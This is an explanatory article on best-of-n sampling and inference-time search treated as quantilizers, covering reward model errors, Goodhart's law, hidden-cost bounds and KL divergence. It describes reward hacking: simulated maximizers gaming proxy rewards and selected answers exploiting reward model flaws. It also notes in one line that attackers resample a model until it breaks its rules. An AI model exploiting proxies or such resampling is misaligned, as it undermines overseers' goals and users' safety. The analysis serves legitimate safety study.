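# Best-of-n sampling and inference-time search as practical quantilizers

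## Choosing among sampled answers with an imperfect score

Best-of-n sampling gets better answers from a language model without retraining it. A program asks the model the same question n times, a scoring function grades the answers, and the user sees only the highest-graded one. Researchers at OpenAI used the method in 2020 to study machine-written summaries. AI companies now use it, or similar methods, in commercial products, training data preparation and benchmark runs. Best-of-n sampling also interests AI safety researchers because it resembles the quantilizer, a 2015 proposal for limiting how hard an AI system optimizes an imperfect goal.

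The method works because a language model can give different answers to the same question. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model and prompt determine a probability distribution over complete answers. Two draws from that distribution usually differ. The temperature setting controls how varied the draws are. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so every draw is the same and there are no alternatives to choose from.

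The distribution before any selection is the base distribution. It is "base" only relative to the selection step, since the model may already have had plenty of training. In *WebGPT*, for instance, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) sampled at temperature 0.8 from a version of GPT-3 that they had already trained to imitate people answering questions with a web browser.

### Reward models and what their scores leave out

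The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs from about 65,000 comparisons. They showed paid labelers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. Then they took a language model that could already write summaries, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to minimize

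loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, other) ),

where x is the post, r is the number the model outputs, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance that a labeler picks either summary, and a lead of one point to a 73% chance. If the model puts the preferred summary one point ahead, the loss on that comparison is 0.31. If it puts that summary one point behind, the loss is 1.31. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

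A reward model outputs a proxy reward, which can differ from the true reward, the quality that people actually want, because the human judgments used for training are imperfect. On a subset of the summary comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Nakano and colleagues had labelers judge answers by the references attached to them, and worried that this encouraged models to cherry-pick quotations that labelers would find convincing even if the quotations misrepresented the evidence as a whole. A reward model that predicted those labelers' ratings perfectly would also give such answers high scores.

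Training then adds errors of its own. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model for summaries on news articles, which it had never seen in training. On average, the larger version agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% agreement among the labelers themselves. But the reward model also made some odd errors. The researchers asked labelers to make small edits that improved existing summaries. When the edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Another check compared a post's title, used as a summary, with the same title repeated twice. The smaller reward model scored the single title higher in 84.6% of cases, and the larger one did so in only 58.4%.

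An average over ordinary pairs of answers does little to reveal errors like these. Selection returns the top-ranked answer, and answers that the reward model overrates are concentrated near the top of the ranking. This is a case of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took this law as the starting point for their experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments cost too much to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They called the large model's score the gold reward, a stand-in for true reward that researchers can compute for every answer.

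### The algorithm

Best-of-n takes a prompt, a scoring function and a number n.

1. Draw n answers independently from the base distribution.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward.

Suppose the prompt asks why leaves turn yellow in autumn, and n is 4. The answers and scores below are invented. The last column gives each answer's percentile rank, the probability that a new sample from the base model scores no higher than that answer.

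| Draw | Answer | Proxy reward | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One vague sentence, correct | 0.2 | 55% |
| 2 | Drifts into advice about raking | −0.8 | 15% |
| 3 | Short, clear and correct | 0.9 | 80% |
| 4 | Long and fluent, with a made-up statistic | 1.6 | 96% |

Best-of-4 returns the long answer with the made-up statistic. Best-of-3 would have returned the short, clear one, which a botanist would prefer. The reward model's scores for the two answers differ by 0.7, which corresponds to a prediction that about 67% of people would prefer the long one. That prediction may be right for readers in a hurry. The fourth draw raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward. None of the three steps uses the true reward, so none could have detected the drop.

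The procedure needs no training and no access to the model's internal parameters. It requires generating n answers instead of one, though they can be generated in parallel. As Stiennon and colleagues pointed out, any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the choice unchanged, so the margin by which an answer wins has no effect. Many papers call the method reranking or rejection sampling, although statisticians use "rejection sampling" for a different procedure.

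### Measuring how far selection goes

Percentile rank is useful because it does not depend on the reward model's arbitrary scale. If no single answer has much probability, the ranks of random draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all n draws rank at or below t is then t^n, and the average rank of the highest-scoring draw is n/(n+1), which is 0.8 for n = 4 and 0.985 for n = 64.

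The same fraction limits how often a selected answer can beat an unselected one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with the reward model as judge, best-of-n beats a fresh draw from the base model at most n/(n+1) of the time. When Nakano and colleagues compared best-of-64 answers with unselected answers from the same model, human judges preferred the selected ones 68% of the time, far below the 98.5% limit for n = 64. Part of that gap comes from error in the reward model, and part comes from disagreement among the judges, which would keep even a perfect selector from winning every vote.

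A second measure, the KL divergence, compares whole distributions: it is the average, over answers drawn from the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its base probability. The unit is the nat. Beirami and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. A model has two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, and the reward model ranks one above the other. Best-of-2 returns the lower-ranked answer only when both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time. The new probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, and the KL divergence is

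(3/4) × ln(0.75/0.5) + (1/4) × ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.13 nats.

With best-of-4, the probabilities move to 15/16 and 1/16, and the divergence rises to 0.46 nats. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and it can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, because a model that always gives the higher-ranked answer has only doubled that answer's probability. Researchers track the divergence because a small value suggests that the model has kept most of its earlier abilities.

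### Origins and present uses

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n mainly to test whether their reward model was a better guide to quality than ROUGE, an older automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary. They selected the best of up to 2,048 summaries by each score and had people judge the winners. They liked the technique's simplicity but called it inefficient. They also used it to choose some of the summaries that labelers compared for the later reward models, selecting them with earlier reward models and with n as high as 512.

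WebGPT used best-of-n sampling in its finished system. Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser and trained it to answer questions from a Reddit forum with references. To get higher reward-model scores from their largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, they tried both best-of-64 sampling and reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters. Human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to the original model's 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little. The researchers offered several explanations for the advantage of best-of-64. One was that browsing is unpredictable, so it helps that a system with 64 attempts can visit many more websites and judge afterwards what it found. Best-of-64 answers also beat those of the human demonstrators in 56% of comparisons. For a given amount of computing power,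 some selection was efficient but a great deal was not. The efficient number of draws ranged from 4 for a model with 760 million parameters to 64 for the largest.

Developers now use best-of-n sampling in training. According to Beirami and colleagues, Meta further trained its Llama 2 models on best-of-n outputs. Several groups have since trained models to imitate the best-of-n distribution directly. The developer then does the selection once, during training, and users get something close to its effect from a single sample. Attackers also use best-of-n, sampling a model repeatedly and keeping an answer that breaks the model's rules.

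Companies sell a broader version of best-of-n sampling called "parallel test-time compute", in which a model runs several times at once to produce a single answer. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel test-time compute. It treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for Pro, but tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, again includes a Pro version for higher-paying customers. In Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025) credits parallel reasoning for a score of 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. The higher score involved running code, so parallel reasoning may not account for the whole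 difference.

These products need not use best-of-n in the strict sense. They can take a vote among parallel runs, or have a model merge the runs into one text. The "ultra" mode that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 uses subagents to speed up complex work, which is very different from ranking several answers to the same question. When a system does have to pick one answer, that choice is the hard part. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) observe in *OpenDeepThink* that sampling many candidates is straightforward, but choosing among them without a reliable check on correctness is a bottleneck, because a language model that grades answers one at a time is noisy and biased.

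Benchmark reports can hide this difficulty. On SRE-Bench, which tests working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks with one attempt each and 99.2% with up to four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. A task counts as solved within four attempts if any one of them succeeds, so the higher figure for each model is what best-of-4 would achieve with a perfect scorer. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures also show how much the benefit of extra samples depends on the base distribution. If that model had the same 55.9% chance of solving every task on each independent attempt, four attempts would have solved about 96% of them. It solved only 68.7%, so its failures must have been concentrated on tasks it rarely solved, where extra samples give any scorer few correct answers to select.

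### Mild or strong optimization

Best-of-n is arguably gentle, because it returns only answers that the base model could have produced unaided. For moderate n, these answers are not even very rare. A fresh draw from the base model outscores the typical best-of-64 winner between 1% and 2% of the time. Best-of-n also has theoretical support. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) proved that properly tuned best-of-n is optimal for winning pairwise comparisons, under minimal conditions on the base model and the reward model.

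Much depends on whether n is "properly tuned". The algorithm sets no upper limit on n, and Gao and colleagues tested values up to 60,000. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of preference training, warns that a larger n makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers. As n grew, the proxy reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, so the proxy reward alone could not show where to stop. Is best-of-n sampling, then, mild or strong optimization?

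## What a quantilizer is and how closely best-of-n matches it

The quantilizer gives "mild optimization" an exact definition, which makes it a useful standard of comparison for best-of-n. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The usual theoretical model of a capable agent is the expected utility maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest expected score. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, describes a maximizer with the goal of making money on the stock market. If the goal leaves out market crashes, nothing stops the maximizer from causing one to make a profit. A quantilizer with the same goal picks at random among the better actions in a base distribution, which might consist of actions a person would plausibly take.

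### Definition and guarantee

A q-quantilizer ranks the possible actions by proxy reward, best first, and keeps those at the top of the list until their base probabilities add up to q. It then chooses at random among them in proportion to their base probabilities. An action with base probability D(a) that falls entirely within the top fraction q is chosen with probability D(a)/q. An action that straddles the cutoff gets the probability left over from the higher-ranked actions, which is never more than D(a)/q.

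For a language model, the actions are its possible answers. Suppose a company asks a model for drafts of a sales email and ranks them by predicted sales. The drafts and numbers below are invented, and q is 0.1.

| Draft, best proxy reward first | Base probability | Probability under the 0.1-quantilizer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises that the product cures back pain | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Offers a discount | 0.06 | 0.60 | 10 |
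| Describes the product clearly | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| Says almost nothing | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The top two drafts take up 8 of the available 10 percentage points. The clear description gets only the remaining 2, and the empty draft gets none. At q = 1, the quantilizer is the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero base probability.

Quantilization is a version of satisficing, the economists' term for accepting an option that is good enough. A plain satisficer, which accepts any action above some threshold, might build a maximizer to do the task, since that would easily meet the threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution rarely includes handing a task over to a maximizer.

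The guarantee concerns harm that the proxy reward leaves out. Call the hidden cost of an action c(a), and suppose that it is never negative. Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. Then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a,

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The top line follows from the definition. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the bottom one. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows what c is or what kind of harm to look for.

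In the email example, suppose the false medical claim costs the company $100,000 in fines and the other drafts have no hidden cost. Unselected emails then cost $2,000 each on average, and the quantilizer's emails cost $20,000, the most the theorem allows. A maximizer would make the false claim every time, at $100,000 per email. The quantilizer's advantage over the maximizer grows as the harmful action gets rarer. If the base model made the claim once in a million drafts, its average cost would be 10 cents per email and the 0.1-quantilizer's would be at most a dollar, while the maximizer's would still be $100,000.

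Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward of any rule that keeps the expected hidden cost within 1/q times the base cost for every possible cost function. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and that action carries all of the hidden cost, the rule breaks the limit. A rule that meets the limit must therefore keep the likelihood ratio of every action at or below 1/q. The way to get the most proxy reward under this cap is to raise the top-ranked action to its limit, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities sum to one, which produces a quantilizer.

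This is a worst-case result. A designer who knows something about which outputs are harmful can do better by using that knowledge, for example by discarding every email that mentions a disease.

The bound depends on the requirement that hidden cost is never negative, which means the proxy reward can miss harms but not benefits. Suppose instead that half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden cost under the base distribution is then zero, and 100 times zero is zero, so the formula would appear to rule out any expected harm. But the actions with high proxy reward might all come from the harmful half, in which case the quantilizer would cause an average harm of 1,000. MIRI lists this among the proposal's known problems, noting that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low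 value.

### When the proxy can err in both directions

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out how much of the guarantee holds without that requirement. He defined a "robust reward problem", in which the true reward of an action is the sum of a proxy reward that the agent can see and a hidden part that it cannot. The designer also supplies demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. The hidden part averages at least −k over the demonstrations. The reasoning is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions has to show it in the demonstrations. The agent must find the strategy with the highest guaranteed true reward over every hidden part that fits these conditions.

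Which strategy wins depends on the limits of the hidden part. If it can never exceed some ceiling c, the expected true reward of a q-quantilizer is at least

(its expected proxy reward) − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

Setting c to zero gives Taylor's guarantee. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer can fall short of its proxy reward by at most 10. If hidden benefits of up to 1 are possible, that bound rises to 19. Possible benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset larger harms in the average over the demonstrations, and selection may then keep the harms and drop the benefits. With a ceiling on hidden benefits, some quantilizer still has the best guarantee available.

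If the hidden part has a floor and no ceiling, quantilizers lose their advantage. A maximizer can lose at most the depth of the floor, and an imitator, which copies the base distribution, can lose at most k. One of these two always has a guarantee at least as good as that of any quantilizer in between.

If hidden harms and benefits can be arbitrarily large, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. Any other strategy makes some action more likely than it is in the base distribution and another less likely. An adversary can attach a hidden harm to the first action and a hidden benefit to the second, sized so that the average reward over the demonstrations stays the same. By making both larger, the adversary can lower the strategy's expected reward by any amount. The argument applies equally to a 0.99-quantilizer, a 0.01-quantilizer and best-of-2.

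Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks with exploitable proxy rewards. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should reach the finish line quickly, but the proxy reward was how far to the right it was at each moment. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely. The data were 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded human attempts at the three tasks, respectively. Carey ranked the attempts by proxy reward and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. He compared these networks with ones that imitated every attempt and with agents that used reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy.

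The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car parked on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in every task. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat the imitator, but quantilizers with larger q barely did. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore overstates the results for these two tasks.

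Video Pinball is the awkward case. It is the only one of the three where the theory offers a guarantee, because the hidden part is a penalty and so can never be positive. Carey points to two sources of error that the theorems ignore. The quantilizers had only a limited set of recordings to stand in for the base distribution, and the trained networks only approximated the selected behavior. The top 1% of 380 pinball recordings is about four games, which is very little to learn from. A language model avoids both problems. It can produce as many fresh samples from the base distribution as the budget allows, and the selected answer is itself one of those samples, so no second network has to imitate it.

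### The same cap on every answer

Best-of-n therefore looks like a natural way to build a quantilizer. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, treats drawing repeated samples from a model and returning the top one as a naive form of quantilizing. If that were exactly right, quantilizers would have been in use since 2020, as best-of-n has. This would be surprising, because *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion took place, describes the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design.

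Best-of-n still has the quantilizer's guarantee. It can return answer a only if a appears among the n draws. Each draw produces a with probability D(a), so the chance that a appears is at most n × D(a). Best-of-n therefore makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under D, which is the same cap that a 1/n-quantilizer has. If hidden costs are never negative, the cost of the chosen answer is at most the total cost of all n draws, so its expected cost is at most n times that of a single draw.

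Neither step depends on the proxy reward, so the bound holds whether the reward model is good or bad. It holds even if a hostile judge reads all n answers and deliberately returns the most harmful one. This is best-of-n's greatest safety advantage, and it is easy to overlook because the method is usually described as maximization.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derived the exact distribution. Their purpose was practical: they wanted to train a model to imitate best-of-n, so they needed a formula to aim at. Assume that no two different answers have the same score. Let p₍<₎(y) be the probability that a fresh draw ranks below answer y, and let p₍≤₎(y) be the probability that it ranks below y or is y itself. Best-of-n returns y with probability

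D(y) × p₍≤₎(y)^(n−1) × Σ [p₍<₎(y)/p₍≤₎(y)]^(i−1), with i running from 1 to n.

The middle factor is at most 1 and shrinks quickly for low-ranked answers. The sum has n terms, none larger than 1, so it cannot exceed n. It is close to n when y is rare, because two draws then almost never coincide.

For the sales emails with n = 10, the formula gives 18% for the false medical claim, 38% for the discount, 33% for the clear description and 11% for the draft that says almost nothing. The expected hidden cost is about $18,300 per email, slightly below the quantilizer's $20,000. But the company sends a useless email 11% of the time, when all ten drafts say almost nothing, which never happens with the quantilizer.

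A cap on every answer also means that an answer with zero base probability keeps zero probability. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n's ability to find a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. Keeping zero-probability answers at zero matters for worst-case guarantees. In Carey's setting, the demonstrations contain no evidence about actions outside the base distribution, so a strategy that gives any probability to such an action can do arbitrarily badly.

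### A different shape

The two rules differ in how they spread probability below the cap. For a long answer with no ties, only its percentile rank u in the base distribution matters. A q-quantilizer chooses evenly from the top fraction q and never from below it. Under best-of-n, the percentile of the chosen answer has density n·u^(n−1), which rises smoothly toward the top, as *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes in its analysis of reward model errors. This density is also the factor by which selection multiplies an answer's probability. Here are the factors for n = 100 and q = 0.01, which share a cap of 100.

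| Percentile of the answer | Factor under best-of-100 | Factor under the 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.5 | 61 | 100 |
| 98 | 14 | 0 |
| 95 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.003 | 0 |

Best-of-100 returns an answer from outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. Its average percentile is 0.990, against 0.995 for the quantilizer that samples from the top 1%. The quantilizer therefore gets more proxy reward under the same cap, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies. A quantilizer that keeps the top 2/(n+1) has the same average percentile as best-of-n. For n = 100, that is roughly the top 2%, with a cap of about 50. Best-of-n therefore allows about twice the worst-case hidden cost of a quantilizer with the same average percentile.

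Best-of-n is exactly a quantilizer with a random cutoff, set by the runner-up, the second-highest-ranked of the n draws. Given the runner-up's percentile, the winner is a random draw from everything in the base distribution that ranks higher. For n = 100, the fraction q of the distribution that ranks above the runner-up is about 2% on average, but it varies a good deal from one run to the next. In about 26% of runs q is below 1%, and best-of-100 then behaves like a quantilizer stricter than 0.01. The average of 1/q is exactly n, which is another way to derive the cap.

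The difference in shape can affect true reward. Write R(u) for the average true reward of answers at percentile u. The expected true reward of a q-quantilizer is the plain average of R over the top fraction q. For best-of-n, it is an average over all percentiles with weights n·u^(n−1). If R keeps rising up to the top percentile, the quantilizer has the higher expected true reward. If the very best-scoring answers are bad and the ones just below them are good, best-of-n can do better, because it puts less weight on the extreme top and more on percentiles below the cutoff. Gui and colleagues propose a test for faulty reward models that compares the average of R over a top slice of answers with its average over all answers. That difference is how much true reward a quantilizer with the same cutoff would gain over unselected answers.

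### A one-in-a-million disaster

The cap is easiest to judge with one rare, harmful answer. Suppose the base model produces this answer once in a million draws on average, and the reward model ranks it above all others. Best-of-n then returns it whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n.

| n | Chance that best-of-n returns it | Chance under a 1/n-quantilizer |
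|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 100% |

A true maximizer would choose the answer every time, but best-of-100 chooses it once in 10,000 questions, even though the reward model's score for it is as wrong as it can be. The small number of draws protects the user. By n = 1,000,000 most of that protection is gone, and at n = 10,000,000 best-of-n is a maximizer for practical purposes.

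A rate of one in 10,000 is low compared with a maximizer's, but it may still be too high. A service that answers a million questions a day would send out a harmful answer about once a day without selection and about 100 times a day with best-of-100. The guarantee only limits how much selection can multiply the base rate, so it is useful only if that rate is low. If the base model produced the harmful answer 1% of the time, best-of-100 could return it 63% of the time, and the bound would be 100 × 1% = 100%, which rules out nothing.

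The base rate must also cover every wording of the harmful answer. Any particular text of a few hundred words has a probability very close to zero, so its cap is also tiny, but there may be billions of ways to phrase the same dangerous advice. The n-fold bound applies to a whole group of answers just as it does to one, so the base rate to use is the probability that a single draw falls anywhere in the group.

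Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of the ranking, their average true rewards under best-of-n differ by at most n × δ times the full range of the true reward. When δ is one in a million and n is 100, the difference is at most one ten-thousandth of the range, which no ordinary benchmark would detect. So a developer who finds that best-of-100 works well has learned little about best-of-1,000,000. Seeing a harmful answer in that top millionth about once takes 10,000 runs of best-of-100, or a million draws, the same number as without selection.

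### Sampling from a quantilizer directly

With more computation, a developer can get the quantilizer's sharp cutoff by drawing N answers, ranking them by proxy reward, and returning one of the top qN at random. The cap of 1/q holds exactly for any N. Each draw has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being the one returned, so the probability of returning answer a is at most N × D(a) × 1/(qN) = D(a)/q. With q = 0.01 and N = 100, only the best answer is kept, so best-of-n is the version of this sampler that needs the least computation.

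A larger N brings the shape closer to the ideal. With N = 1,000 and q = 0.01, the program picks at random from the top ten. The returned answer then comes from outside the true top 1% about 12% of the time, down from 37% for best-of-100, and the average percentile rises from 0.990 to 0.9945. This takes ten times as many draws. Best-of-181 reaches the same average percentile with far fewer draws, but it raises the cap from 100 to 181. It will often be the better choice for someone concerned mostly with compute, while the 1,000-draw version suits someone worried about rare disasters, because the extra samples improve quality without making the worst case any worse.

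Another approach is to fix a minimum score in advance and keep drawing until an answer beats it. If exactly a fraction q of answers would beat the minimum, the result is a perfect quantilizer and takes 1/q draws on average, the same as best-of-n with the same cap. The minimum is hard to set because it differs from prompt to prompt. The program has to estimate it from samples each time, and an estimate that is too high makes the selection stricter than the developer intended.

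### What the guarantee depends on

All of these bounds, for quantilizers and for best-of-n alike, rest on the same few premises, and real systems can violate each of them.

- Every draw must come from the base distribution. Independent draws ensure this. A search that shows the model its earlier answers and their scores, and asks for something better, does not: later drafts then follow a distribution that the scores have already shaped, and counting the drafts no longer limits how likely a given answer can become.
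- The base distribution must be safe on average. MIRI stresses how strongly the proposal depends on this choice, and it is a harder condition for a model with heavy reinforcement learning behind it than for one that mostly imitates people.
- Selection must happen once. Sessa and colleagues point out that best-of-n applied to the output of best-of-n amounts to best-of-n², so two rounds of best-of-100 allow a factor of 10,000, and a long chain of selected steps can go much further.
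- Hidden costs must never be negative, or at least hidden benefits must have a known and modest limit.

The last premise is probably the least troubling for chatbots. A reward model may well underrate a plain, useful answer, but the missed benefit is usually small compared with the disasters a safety guarantee is meant to cover, and Carey's formula can account for it. The premise looks weaker for an agent that makes consequential decisions, because its ordinary actions can do great good as well as great harm.

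### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few bits?

A more basic objection is that the mathematics is correct but adds nothing new. On this view, a q-quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer that is allowed to output only log₂(1/q) bits. Researchers had long considered containing a dangerous AI by restricting its output, and many had concluded that restriction alone was not enough. If quantilization is equivalent to restricting output, it should not reassure anyone who already thought that approach was inadequate.

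One half of the equivalence is easy to see in best-of-n. If an arbitrarily clever judge chooses from a numbered list of 100 draws from the base model, the judge contributes only a number from 1 to 100, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Choosing among 60,000 draws, the largest number in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, takes about 16 bits, and choosing among a million takes about 20.

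The other half is that a quantilizer is at least as capable as an optimizer with a small output. This requires assuming that the base distribution consists of random strategies, such as random computer programs, and that any strategy describable in b bits makes up at least a 2^(−b) share of them, up to a constant factor. Then a quantilizer with q a little below 2^(−b) does at least as well as the best b-bit strategy, because that strategy alone is common enough to fill the top q of the ranking. If the best b-bit strategy is catastrophic but has a high proxy reward, the quantilizer will find it too.

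But nobody proposes to quantilize over random programs. Almost every random sequence of motor commands makes a robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over such sequences would need an extremely small q to do anything useful, and would then be as dangerous as an optimizer. Over a distribution of human behavior, a modest q is enough. If people steering the robot by remote control make coffee successfully half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts should succeed nearly always, and its 2 bits of selection can only choose among things that people do. The objection is right about how much selection contributes, but it leaves out the base distribution, which supplies nearly all of a best-of-n system's competence.

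Bits are a convenient unit for comparing the strength of selection with the rarity of a dangerous answer. An answer with a base probability of one in a million is about 20 bits away from an ordinary draw. Best-of-100 supplies fewer than 7 bits of selection, so it rarely produces such an answer. But a brilliant answer may be just as rare as a terrible one. Jermyn argues that a model that returns a single sample of what a random good person would do is very unlikely to take over the world, and also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution. Raising n makes both more likely by up to the same factor.

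Jermyn suggests partly getting around this by telling the model in the prompt that the writer is good and extremely capable. Better answers then become common before any selection, so a small n is enough to find one. But the n-fold cap is now relative to the new base distribution, so if the prompt also makes harmful answers more common, the cap on their probability rises too.

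## The KL cost of best-of-n

The n-fold cap limits how much best-of-n can favor any single answer. The KL divergence measures how strongly it favors the answers it returns on average, and researchers report that figure far more often than the cap. Since the summarization work of 2020, they have usually computed it from a short formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose that no single answer has much probability and that no two answers tie. The percentile u of the answer that best-of-n returns then has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection multiplies that answer's probability. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this factor over the returned answers:

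KL = average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u).

The average of ln u follows from looking at −ln u, where u is a draw's percentile. For random draws from the base distribution, −ln u follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The draw with the highest percentile has the smallest −ln u, and the smallest of n such values averages 1/n. The average of ln u for that draw is therefore −1/n, which gives the formula. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the formula with a similar change to exponential variables.

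| n | ln n | (n − 1)/n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

The divergence would equal the ln n term alone if selection made every returned answer n times as likely. Many returned answers come from slightly below the very top, where the factor is smaller, which reduces the divergence by almost one nat. For large n, the geometric mean of this factor is therefore about n/e, or 37 for best-of-100.

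The KL divergence grows slowly because each extra draw is less likely to be the best so far. Going from 100 draws to 200 adds about 0.69 nats, and so does going from one million to two million, because in both cases the new draws have an even chance of containing the winner. Reaching D nats takes about e^(D+1) draws, so 10 nats takes about 60,000 and 20 nats about 1.3 billion. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) concludes that best-of-n is suitable only for a small amount of optimization. In OpenAI's summarization experiments, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. The post adds that at small divergences, best-of-n gains more per nat than reinforcement learning does.

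### When the formula is too high

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their model with two equally likely answers, best-of-n returns the lower-ranked one with probability 2^(−n), so the exact divergence is

(1 − 2^(−n)) × ln[2(1 − 2^(−n))] + 2^(−n) × ln[2 × 2^(−n)].

| n | Formula | Exact divergence | Estimator of Beirami and colleagues |
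|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The formula keeps growing, but the exact value stops at ln 2.

The error becomes clear if each answer occupies a block of percentiles as wide as its base probability. The formula counts a preference for percentile 0.9 over percentile 0.6 as a change in the output, but in the two-answer model both percentiles belong to the same answer, so the output is unchanged. By the data processing inequality, merging outcomes in this way can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. Mroueh used this inequality to extend the upper bound to scores that give many answers the same value. Such ties can lower the divergence as much as repeated answers can. If the score is a pass or fail on a test that half of all answers pass, the exact divergence is the same as in the two-answer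 model, even if the model has billions of possible answers.

The formula's error is small for long, varied answers. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the formula for best-of-100 is at most 0.02 nats too high. The error can be large for short factual questions. With Google's Gemma 9B model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already far off at n = 20.

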